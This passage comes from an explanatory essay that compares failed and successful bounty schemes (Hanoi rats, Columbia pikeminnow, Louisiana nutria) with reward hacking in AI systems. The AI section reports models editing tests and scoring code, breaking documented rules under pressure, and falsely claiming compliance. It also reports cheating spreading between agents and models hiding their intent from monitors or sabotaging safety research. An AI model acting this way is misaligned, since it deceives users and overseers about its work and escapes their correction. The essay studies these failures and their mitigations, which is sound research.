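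*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what a city would want to know. It applies only to a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some existing behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the existing behaviour does. Like Neth's Actual Balance, this definition makes the comparison with how things already stand, so a bounty can fall far short of the ideal and still not count as hackable.

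### Which kind of Goodhart's law was Hanoi?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, which help to describe how a proxy comes apart from its goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy is an imperfect guide even in ordinary conditions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

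In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds over the usual range but changes when the proxy is pushed far beyond it. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy does not affect how well the goal is met. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of an AI system's answers. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

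In *adversarial* Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, people try to game the proxy. The other variants describe how the relationship between proxy and goal breaks, but this one describes who breaks it, so an exploit can be adversarial and also belong to another variant, as all the documented exploits in Hanoi do.

| Exploit | How the link failed | Also adversarial? |
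| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off tails and releasing the rats | Causal, since taking a tail does not kill the rat | Yes |
| Smuggling | Causal, since a tail from elsewhere adds to the count without removing a rat from Hanoi | Yes |
| Farming | Extremal if people began only when wild rats became scarce, otherwise causal | Yes |
| Handing in dying rats (undocumented) | Regressional, since some dead rats never measured a real reduction | Not necessarily |

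Farming is the hardest case to classify. In the model of hunting and rearing, the number of tails is a good guide to the number of wild rats killed until catching a rat costs more than farming one. Extra tails then come from farmed rats, which is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. But if rearing was cheaper than catching from the first day, tails were never a good guide under the bounty. The farms would then be a causal failure like the others, because producing a tail from a farmed rat does nothing to the wild ones. Nobody recorded when the farms started or what they cost, so we cannot tell which kind of failure they were.

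The main reason to distinguish the variants is that they suggest different remedies. A more accurate count would help with regressional errors, but it would not stop smugglers, whose tails the clerk already counts correctly. To fix the causal failures, the city needed to reward something that people could produce only by removing a local rat.

### What the theorems leave out

None of these results gives the probability that a particular bounty will fail. Two rewards can be proved hackable by finding a single pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders, however unlikely anyone is to switch between them. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each reversal by the chance that an agent will encounter it, but that would require a theory of how agents search for ways to earn more. The proof about omitted values concerns the long run and, as Neth points out, doesn't show how quickly that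 outcome arrives. In Hanoi, the authorities discovered the exploits after about three months, which may have been long before the bounty would have caused the most harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether a proxy does harm depends critically on how often it is wrong by a very large amount. If huge errors are common enough, pushing the proxy ever higher can damage the goal instead of merely ceasing to help. Suppose Hanoi had given permanent jobs to the ten people who delivered the most rat tails. Most of them would have been good rat catchers if the only errors were small mistakes in counting, but if a few had rat farms that produced thousands of tails, the city would have hired the farmers. To use this result, a designer would have to know how large the errors can become, and a new bounty may create larger ones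 than anybody has seen.

The economists' models can predict what people will do only if the costs are known. In the three-action example, with the same rule and token throughout, the best bounty is zero when rearing costs the same as killing and 0.2 when it costs twice as much. At ten times the cost, which may be closer to the truth for cobras, the best bounty is 0.43, and the surplus rises from 0.05 to 0.19. An official in Hanoi could have estimated the cost of rearing by keeping a few rats in a cage for three months and recording what they ate and how many young they had.

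## Do AI systems that understand the intent still follow only the letter?

An AI system has no use for money, so a reward affects it differently from how it affected a Hanoi rat farmer, who raised rats for the money. In *reinforcement learning*, a program attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

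*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a training method that developers now commonly use for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above average, so what the model did there becomes more likely. The other three are 0.25 below, so what it did in those becomes less likely. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. The calculation uses only the scores, so it reinforces a trick as much as an honest solution that earns the same score.

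Researchers use the term *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, for cases where an AI system obtains reward in a way its designers did not intend. The name can mislead, because a model usually receives no reward after training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, treats exploits after training as evidence of what the model learned during it. A trained model can keep its habits after the rewards stop, unlike Hanoi's residents, who had no reason to cut off tails once the city stopped paying.

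### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

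Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell this story in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. They point out that nobody could have found the fault by looking at the reward alone. The same reward would probably not have taught the program to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon.

An agent can exploit a flawed reward or a flawed environment, and experiments in the combat game StarCraft II provide an example of each. In one experiment, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents learned to spare those units, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. In another, agents that were supposed to learn to defeat opposing teams instead learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own software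 then took over and did the fighting. A designer can fix the shield problem by changing what earns reward, and the handover problem by changing what the agents can do. The distinction is not sharp, since a designer could also address the handover by changing the reward to penalise agents for leaving the area.

The shields come closest to a strict cobra effect. The agents gained by letting the shields they were rewarded for destroying grow back, like a rat catcher who spares a rat so that it can breed, but they did not make the shields themselves. In a strict case, a system would create the faults it earns reward for fixing, such as a coding agent that inserts bugs in order to repair them. Neither this collection nor the language model experiments below document such a case. Most of those experiments check whether a program passes a fixed set of tests, so a model would gain nothing by adding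 faults. It could gain if a developer rewarded each repair separately.

### Can the model tell that the user would object?

Unlike the CoastRunners program, which had learned nothing about what people want from a race, language models have learned a great deal about what people want, so simple ignorance can't explain their exploits. METR tested o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, on tasks in software and AI research. It found o3 altering the scoring code, or looking up an answer the scoring system had already computed, instead of solving the problem. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

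How often o3 did this depended heavily on the task. METR found exploits in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common in a second set, which included one task where o3 eventually tried an exploit in every run. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to exploit. METR suspects that this also prompted o3 to try exploits, though the rate may have been higher simply because the tasks were harder.

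A model's answer when questioned afterwards is fairly weak evidence of what it was doing at the time, because being asked can prompt it to reconsider. Its written reasoning is better evidence. OpenAI ran a METR classifier over 2,752 past queries to o3 and shared the 15 most suspicious results and 10 others chosen at random. In the cases the classifier flagged, METR's reviewers found that o3 had reasoned about the exploit in much the same terms as it later used in its output.

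METR also tried adding a sentence to the prompt on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results. It is an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

| Added to the prompt | Runs with an exploit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
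| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 70 and 95 per cent is only five runs, so the request to use intended methods probably didn't make exploits more frequent. None of the sentences came close to stopping them.

People who attempted the same tasks earned more money for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

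### When the tests contradict the instructions

METR had to judge case by case whether a model had cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by setting tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. They took programming tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written description. If the description implies the right answer is 2, for example, the altered test requires 3. They instructed the model to follow the description, so any program that passed must have violated that instruction.

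GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks in one set based on repairs to real software. It passed 54 per cent in another version of that set, in which two tests contradicted each other, and only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with a single altered test.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the puzzles. Under the loosest wording, the model had to both follow the description and pass all the tests, without changing them. Under the strictest, it had to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not tailor the program to the tests. On puzzles with contradictory tests, moving from the loosest to the strictest wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

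The loosely worded prompt contained two incompatible instructions without ranking them. A model that chose to satisfy the tests had guessed wrongly about what the user wanted but had not defied anyone. That seems to explain GPT-5's behaviour on the puzzles well. It explains the software repairs much less well, because GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of them under the strict wording and only 66 per cent under a looser prompt.

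Many of these passes broke the letter of the instructions as well as the spirit. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on the repairs mainly by editing the tests, which every version of the prompt forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Like a pupil who logs books he has never opened, the models satisfied only the automatic check, which covered less than the user's written instructions. Neither kind of cheating is gaming in the strict sense, which requires meeting the stated conditions.

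Newer models may behave better on this point. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven of the repair tasks. None edited a protected test under ordinary conditions, or when told that another agent had done so. When a forged message claimed the edit was authorised, Sol made it in 2 of 7 runs with unrestricted tools and in none of 7 with more cumbersome tools. Gemini made the edit in 1 of 5 runs under a different prompt and undid it on the next turn.

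The samples are tiny, and Zhang's main measure counts only edits to the tests, not programs written to recognise the tests. Rogero cites evidence that exploits persist in other forms. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. That month the software company Cursor used a model to audit Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The audit classed 63 per cent of the successful solutions as retrieving a known fix instead of working one out.

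### Rules that the user does not repeat

Users rarely state every rule that applies to a task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters where a rule is written. It uses 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each scenario, a well-meaning user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent cannot complete it without breaking a rule that the user has no power to lift. For example, a payment may lack a required second signature. In one version the user states the rule in the request, and in the other it appears only in an internal document that the task refers to.

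Lee and colleagues ran 12 openly available models with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to complete the work, a sentence telling the agent not to stop until it was done, and up to six automatic reminders.

| Where the rule is written | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
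| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Models had nearly always seen the documented rules they broke. Under pressure, 98.3 per cent of violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The most common reason agents gave for going ahead was the user's goal.

The model Gemma 4 12B was asked to release a research grant that had only one of its two required signatures. It stopped twice, but after the second reminder it sent the money through an option that the document reserved for payments returned by the bank. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the model followed it through six reminders.

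The models differed widely from the averages. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, violation rates ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Some models also misreported what they had done. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied after 12 of 20 sampled violations, which is much closer to fraud than to gaming. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so the figures may not apply to the most widely used systems. But the leading companies' models can also misbehave when a task is blocked. According to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account, in which agents trained to persist rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

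### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also adopt an interpretation of the rules from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by using a trick the instructions forbade. When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

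Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence described how the check worked, and cheating was still banned, but many agents evidently acted as though it were allowed.

When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

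A cheat in the record gives other agents working code and suggests that the system tolerates cheating. The effect of the labels supports the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that having a method matters too. Zhang may have found no effect from other agents' behaviour because the models in that study only read a report that someone had edited a test and saw no solution they could copy. Different models and stricter instructions could also explain the result.

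The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated. Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

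Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings about the faulty test. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 per cent still cheated despite a warning. Not every capable model copies cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception throughout, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat.

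### Why would a model do what the user would refuse?

A model may exploit a rule because it cannot identify what the user wants. It may be able to describe what the user wants but have learned in training to pursue the reward anyway. Or it may face conflicting instructions and prioritize the wrong one. All of these can produce the same exploit, so telling them apart requires changing a suspected cause and checking whether the exploit goes away.

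If ignorance of the intent causes an exploit, telling the model the intent should stop it. Ignorance can explain the boat's behavior, and perhaps o3's exploits on tasks where it thought they were what the user wanted, but it can't explain why some agents write down a rule and then break it.

If training is the cause, exploits should become more common after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by giving the first more reinforcement learning. Only three of the eight test settings involved coding. In one of the eight, a customer service agent could protect its rating by sending the rating link to friendly customers but not to angry ones. In all four pairs, the model with more training exploited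 the settings more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings, which resemble much of the training, and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase may be because the models became more skilled, since the earlier ones sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, which trains the model to believe that the grader rewards one programming style while the user prefers another. A model that knows only the grader's preference may adopt that style to get the reward, or because it infers that the user likes the style too. When the two preferences conflict, a shift towards the grader's style can no longer count as serving the user. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader,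 and increasingly so as its training progressed. This is the best evidence that training itself can lead a model to pursue the reward, though it concerns one model with artificially altered beliefs.

If conflicting instructions are the cause, a clear ranking of them should be enough. That is what happened with GPT-5 on the puzzles.

| Explanation | What would support it | Best evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
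| The model does not know the intent | It misstates the intent beforehand and stops once someone explains it | The CoastRunners program, and some of METR's tasks |
| Training points it at the reward | Exploits increase with training and follow the grader against the user | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' four pairs, and o3 in the test by Højmark and colleagues |
| It misjudges conflicting instructions | A clear ranking ends the exploits | GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 per cent on the puzzles |

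For recent models, ignorance is the weakest of these explanations. The other two are harder to separate, because training may be why a model gives too much weight to the check when instructions conflict. To help separate them, researchers could take the same model before and after reinforcement learning, ask it what the user wants before it acts, and then give it conflicting instructions with a clearly stated priority. If only the trained version states the intent correctly and still satisfies the check, training is the cause. None of these studies combines all of those steps.

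### The prompt as an incomplete statement of intent

Even a model that does not seek reward has to work from what the user wrote. Belenky and colleagues describe a prompt as a "lossy projection" of the user's intent. The prompt leaves out, among other things, alternatives that the user considered and rejected. Much like someone who signs an incomplete contract, a user who asks for a fast program may get one that is fast but impossible to maintain.

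*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trouble can also come from the test conditions. It separates a *requirement gap*, between what people want and what they have written down, from a *model gap*, between the test conditions and the real world. Its example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test, but its program saved no data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program generated each value again on request.

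The written requirements did not say that the store must keep the data people give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of this. More realistic test data would have exposed the trick even with the same written requirements. A mathematical proof would not have helped, because it could show only that the program meets those requirements under the assumed conditions.

They argue that no one can generally certify that either gap is closed, for much the same reasons H. L. A. Hart gave for thinking that no rule could settle every case in advance. For instance, someone may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid one out.

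This account explains the store that stored nothing much better than it explains the experiments with faulty tests. Vaid's instructions and the strict version of ImpossibleBench both forbade the trick, so a longer prompt could not have told those models anything important about what the user wanted. Aristotle's test is to ask what the rule's maker would have said about the case, and o3's ten answers of no suggest that a model can sometimes apply it quite well. The difficulty then is getting the answer to affect what the model does.

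### Exploits that bring other misbehaviour with them

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that learning to exploit tests can lead a model to do worse things than write bad software. As Rogero summarises the study, a model that learned to exploit its rewards in training also became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

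This is like people who farmed rats for the bounty going on to rob their neighbours. A likely reason is that training reinforces more than the particular trick. A model rewarded for doing something it can tell is forbidden may also learn to do other forbidden things. This explanation fits the remedy Anthropic tried.

### What developers have tried

An early proposal was *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put forward in 2017. The system treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously elsewhere. In Hanoi, such a system would take the cent per tail as good evidence that the officials wanted wild rats dead, but not that they wanted rat farms. The original experiments used only small simulated worlds. The method also needs some account of which situations the designer was thinking about,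 and that is a large part of what a prompt to a language model leaves out.

The easiest remedies change the task rather than the model. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person. On the contradictory software repairs, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that giving models a way out, or explicitly banning a particular exploit, substantially reduces gaming but does not end it.

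Anthropic's remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model may still exploit it, but it is then following instructions, so training does not reward it for defying them. Similarly, if the head teacher announced that skimming was fine, a pupil who skimmed for the money would not also be learning to disobey.

Rogero counts this among the more successful mitigations and notes that it also helps developers see where their rewards can be exploited. But nobody understands very well why it works. Jan Dubiński and colleagues later found that common interventions of this sort can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. The effect also depends on when the model is given permission. Permission during training is supposed to limit what the model learns from an exploit, but in Vaid's experiments,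 models that had already been trained cheated far more when given a sentence that merely sounded like permission.

METR warns that the obvious alternative, penalising every exploit a monitor catches, also rewards exploits the monitor misses. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which this happened. Under strong training pressure, models kept exploiting their tasks but stopped revealing their intention to do so in their written reasoning. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring, then fixing it instead of penalising the model.

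Penalties can also teach a model to do nothing. Suppose an honest attempt at a task accidentally breaks a rule one time in ten, and each violation loses a point. If success earns nothing, trying scores −0.1 on average, while doing nothing scores 0. If success earns a point and one attempt in five succeeds, trying scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average and is the better policy. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, trying scores −0.05, and doing nothing is better.

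In the most extreme case, Li and Shi trained models with a penalty and no reward for success, and the success rate fell to zero in every run. Combining the penalty with a reward for success worked much better. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained with both committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one rewarded only for success. Their success rates were similar, at 10 and 12 per cent, and the model trained with both took roughly three times as many productive actions.

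Li and Shi got reliable results on their other tasks only when they also rewarded the model for taking the permitted step and showed it a few examples of doing so. They advise developers to penalise only definite actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting files, and never a lack of progress, since a model can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing. This limits what the method can cover: it would not have penalised the agent that built the key-value store, because that agent took no forbidden action that a program could have recognised.

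## Which features predict the failure, and what can a designer change?

According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal when it has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it, some of which do little for the goal. Higher stakes increase this pressure. The researchers suspect that a more complicated system does too, because it contains more ways to raise the proxy that a designer has overlooked, but they say this still needs rigorous testing.

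Almost every public bounty meets both conditions. A reward without consequences would attract nobody, and there is nearly always more than one way to obtain what the bounty pays for, such as a tail. The conditions therefore explain why bounties are at risk, but not why Hanoi's bounty collapsed within months while one on fish in the Columbia River has run since 1991.

John and colleagues answer that the pressure leads to failure only when nothing constrains it. Some proxies have a direct causal link to the goal, like the "index" signals in biology that an animal cannot fake. Managers can watch how their staff work as well as read their figures. Competition can also constrain the designer, because a company that rewards the wrong thing for too long loses to its rivals. John and colleagues expect failures to last longest where designers face few such constraints. Hanoi doesn't fit that very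 well, because its colonial government answered to hardly anyone in the city, yet gave up the rat hunt soon after discovering the farms.

To judge an offer in advance, a designer needs something more specific to look for. The cases so far suggest six warning signs:

- People can produce the token without the event it is supposed to prove.
- People can make the rewarded thing, or bring it in from elsewhere, for less than the reward.
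- There is no baseline, so the designer also pays for things that would have happened anyway.
- Nobody measures the goal separately from the tokens.
- The people collecting the reward do not care about the goal.
- The designer is slow to change the rule.

This list comes mostly from failures, so failures are bound to fit it. A better test is whether schemes that worked lack these features.

### The pikeminnow bounty on the Columbia River

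The northern pikeminnow eats young salmon on their way to the sea. Dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers have made this easier by slowing the water, crowding the salmon together and stunning some of them, the Associated Press (2006) reported. To offset some of the damage, the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' electricity, pays anglers for every pikeminnow at least nine inches long. *Report on the Predation Index, Predator Control Fisheries, and Program Evaluation* (Brill, Chambliss and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the 1980s suggesting that removing 10 to 20 per cent of the larger pikeminnow each year could reduce the species' predation on salmon by up to 40 per cent.

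The organisers avoid the word "bounty" because they want to reduce the number of big pikeminnow, not exterminate them. This modest target also protects the scheme from farming. In the earlier model of hunting and rearing, farms become attractive once hunters have made wild animals scarce. A programme that leaves at least 80 per cent of the fish in the river each year may never make them scarce enough.

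In 2025, 1,501 anglers turned in 150,456 fish and earned about $1.45 million. They received $6 each for their first 25 fish, $8 each for the next 175 and $10 for every fish after that. The top twenty anglers averaged 4,133 fish each, according to the Northern Pikeminnow Sport-Reward Program's *Catch Cash*, so together they caught about 55 per cent of the total. The highest earner made $159,310.

With that much money available, the organisers check where the fish come from. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Special Northern Pikeminnow Sport Reward Fishery*, anglers must register each day before they fish and return to the same station with their catch before it closes that day. They must have caught every fish themselves, and the fish must be alive or fresh, not frozen. This makes it hard to bring in a frozen stockpile of pikeminnow from another river. Staff then clip each fish's tail fin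 or cut the fish open so nobody can sell it twice. The nine-inch minimum probably also discourages farming, since a farmer would have to feed a fish until it reached that length to earn at most $10.

The rule against handing in other people's fish is also meant to stop anglers from pooling their catch to get the higher payments per fish. Someone with 200 fish earns 25 × $6 + 175 × $8 = $1,550, so two such anglers earn $3,100. If one of them claimed all 400, he would earn $3,550. This would be fraud, but it would not harm the salmon, since all 400 pikeminnow would still be dead.

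The most useful safeguard is a measurement that does not depend on the number of fish people sell. Biologists catch pikeminnow, tag them and put them back. A manager quoted in The Chronicle's *Managers Defend Columbia River Pikeminnow Releases for Reward Program* explained that the releases, which some anglers have objected to, add no fish to the river and let staff estimate what share of the population anglers catch. Suppose biologists tag 1,000 fish and anglers bring back 116. Anglers have probably caught about 11.6 per cent of all the pikeminnow. If someone also sold the programme 50,000 fish from a farm, the bill would rise by up to $500,000, but no more tagged fish would come in, and the estimate would stay at 11.6 per cent. A designer who saw sales rise sharply without any change in the estimate would know that something was wrong.

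The actual estimate for 2025 was also 11.6 per cent, with a margin of error from 9.1 to 14.6. From this, Brill and colleagues project that pikeminnow will eat about 25 per cent fewer young salmon in 2026 than before the programme. That figure comes from a model, not a count of surviving salmon, and covers only one predator. Smallmouth bass and walleye have been increasing, and in some places there is evidence that other predators are making up for the missing pikeminnow.

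It is harder to say whether the programme is worth its cost. In 2006 the Associated Press reported that it cost $3.8 million a year and saved about 3.8 million young salmon, which would generate $2.7 million to $9.9 million according to an economic study. But 14 populations of salmon and steelhead in the river basin were still listed as threatened or endangered. The evidence does suggest that the anglers, unlike Hanoi's rat catchers, are doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They catch real pikeminnow from the right rivers in roughly the intended numbers.

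### Nutria tails in Louisiana

Louisiana pays for severed nutria tails, even frozen or salted ones, although paying for tails went wrong in Hanoi. In the 2024–25 season, 225 people delivered 357,015 tails at $6 each, according to *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025* (Manuel, 2025).

One reason the nutria reward has not failed as Hanoi's did may be that participants shoot most of the animals. They reported shooting 87 per cent of the nutria and trapping the other 13 per cent. Someone planning to cut off a tail and release the animal would not shoot it. If those reports are accurate, at most about an eighth of the tails could have come from animals that were released.

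The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program* also requires participants to register the land they will hunt on, with the landowner's signature, and to declare where they took their animals. Tails must be whole and more than seven inches long, which makes it hard to sell one tail as two. Contractors count the tails in front of the participant, state employees audit the counts at random, and the tails go into a supervised waste pit where nobody can retrieve them.

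These checks are weaker than those on the Columbia. Someone keeping nutria in a shed could claim to have caught them in the marsh behind it. The most productive participant in 2024–25 delivered 63,118 tails, an average of 478 per day of the season. That person may have had a large crew, and the number is not evidence of cheating, but a designer worried about farmed or imported tails would start by visiting the land that participant named.

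Louisiana measures the damage it wants to prevent, which is the strongest part of its program and was the weakest part of Hanoi's. Every spring, observers fly by helicopter along 155 lines across the coastal marshes, covering more than 2,300 miles, and map the places where nutria have eaten the vegetation. They multiply the damaged area by 3.75 to allow for the marsh they cannot see. The estimate fell from 79,444 acres in 2002, just before the payments began, to 3,854 in 2025.

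The payments probably explain much of the fall in damage, but not all of it. Damage had already fallen by about 23,000 acres between 1999 and 2002, and there is no similar coast without a bounty for comparison. The yearly figures are mixed. When the catch dropped to 170,471 in 2017–18, damage nearly tripled, from 5,866 acres to 16,424. Yet in 2021–22 and 2022–23 the catches were only a little higher, and damage stayed below 5,000 acres. The helicopter crews also leave out swamps, where they cannot reliably see damage from the air. Manuel expects more nutria to move there as the open marsh deteriorates, which would make the coast look healthier in the estimate than it is.

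The survey also reveals a flaw in the rule. About 93 per cent of the damage that observers found in 2025 was in Terrebonne Parish, but fewer than 10 per cent of the tails came from there. A tail earns $6 wherever the nutria lived, so hunters have no particular reason to go where the marsh is suffering. (Some parishes may of course have little damage because people hunt there so heavily.)

### Did Denmark's rat law anticipate breeding?

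Denmark began paying for rats nationwide in July 1907, five years after Hanoi, and *The Rat and Civilisation*, a book by the engineer Zuschlag, had helped to persuade it. Hanoi let residents cut off the tails, but in Copenhagen the staff did it when someone brought in a rat, according to *War on Rats*, a newspaper article of 1909. They put the tail and the body into separate airtight containers, counted the tails each night, and burned everything at the gasworks. Another newspaper item, *War of Extermination on Rats*, explains that they removed the tails so that nobody could claim a second reward for the same body.

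Neither article mentions breeding, so they leave open whether the law's authors had considered it. Their figures suggest that breeding rats for the reward would have been unprofitable. The reward was between a halfpenny and a penny, depending on the district, and Zuschlag estimated that a rat cost at least a farthing (a quarter of a penny) a day to keep. Food would therefore have used up the whole reward in two to four days. Zuschlag was campaigning for the law and had reason to choose a high figure, and a farmer could have fed the rats scraps. But even at a tenth of his estimate, food would have used up the reward in 20 to 40 days.

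The number of rats caught in Copenhagen fell from 213,068 in the first year to 121,269 in 1913–14 and 84,222 in 1918–19, even though the reward had risen from 8 to 10 øre (City of London Medical Officer of Health, 1920). This counts against large-scale rat farming, because large farms could have kept up their deliveries as wild rats became scarcer. The seasonal pattern also counts against it, since from the second year on the catch was always lowest between January and March, as one would expect if people were hunting wild rats.

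A falling catch does not prove there are fewer rats, since people may just have lost interest. The officer thought the drop after 1915 might reflect wartime food shortages or less hunting. He was open to paying for rats in London, but only with "certain fundamental controls".

### Which warning signs separate the successes from the failures?

In the table, "yes" always means that a scheme had the warning sign. Some entries are judgements based on thin evidence, especially those for Hanoi and Copenhagen.

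| Scheme | Token without the event | Cheap to make or import | No baseline | Goal unmeasured | Agents indifferent to goal | Slow to change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanoi rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Failed |
| Waste-gas credits | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Fort Benning pigs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Failed |
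| Utica guns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one seller | No | Exploited |
| Columbia pikeminnow | No | Probably not | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Largely worked |
| Louisiana nutria | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Largely worked |
| Copenhagen rats | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |

Cheap production is the best predictor of failure among these cases. Every scheme that failed or was open to exploitation had it, and neither of the two that largely worked clearly had it. A designer can also check for it in advance by comparing the cost of production with the reward. Both a piglet near Fort Benning and the printer in the Utica case cost less than a single reward. The Hanoi case is weaker support than the table suggests, because the main evidence that rats were cheap to raise is that people raised them.

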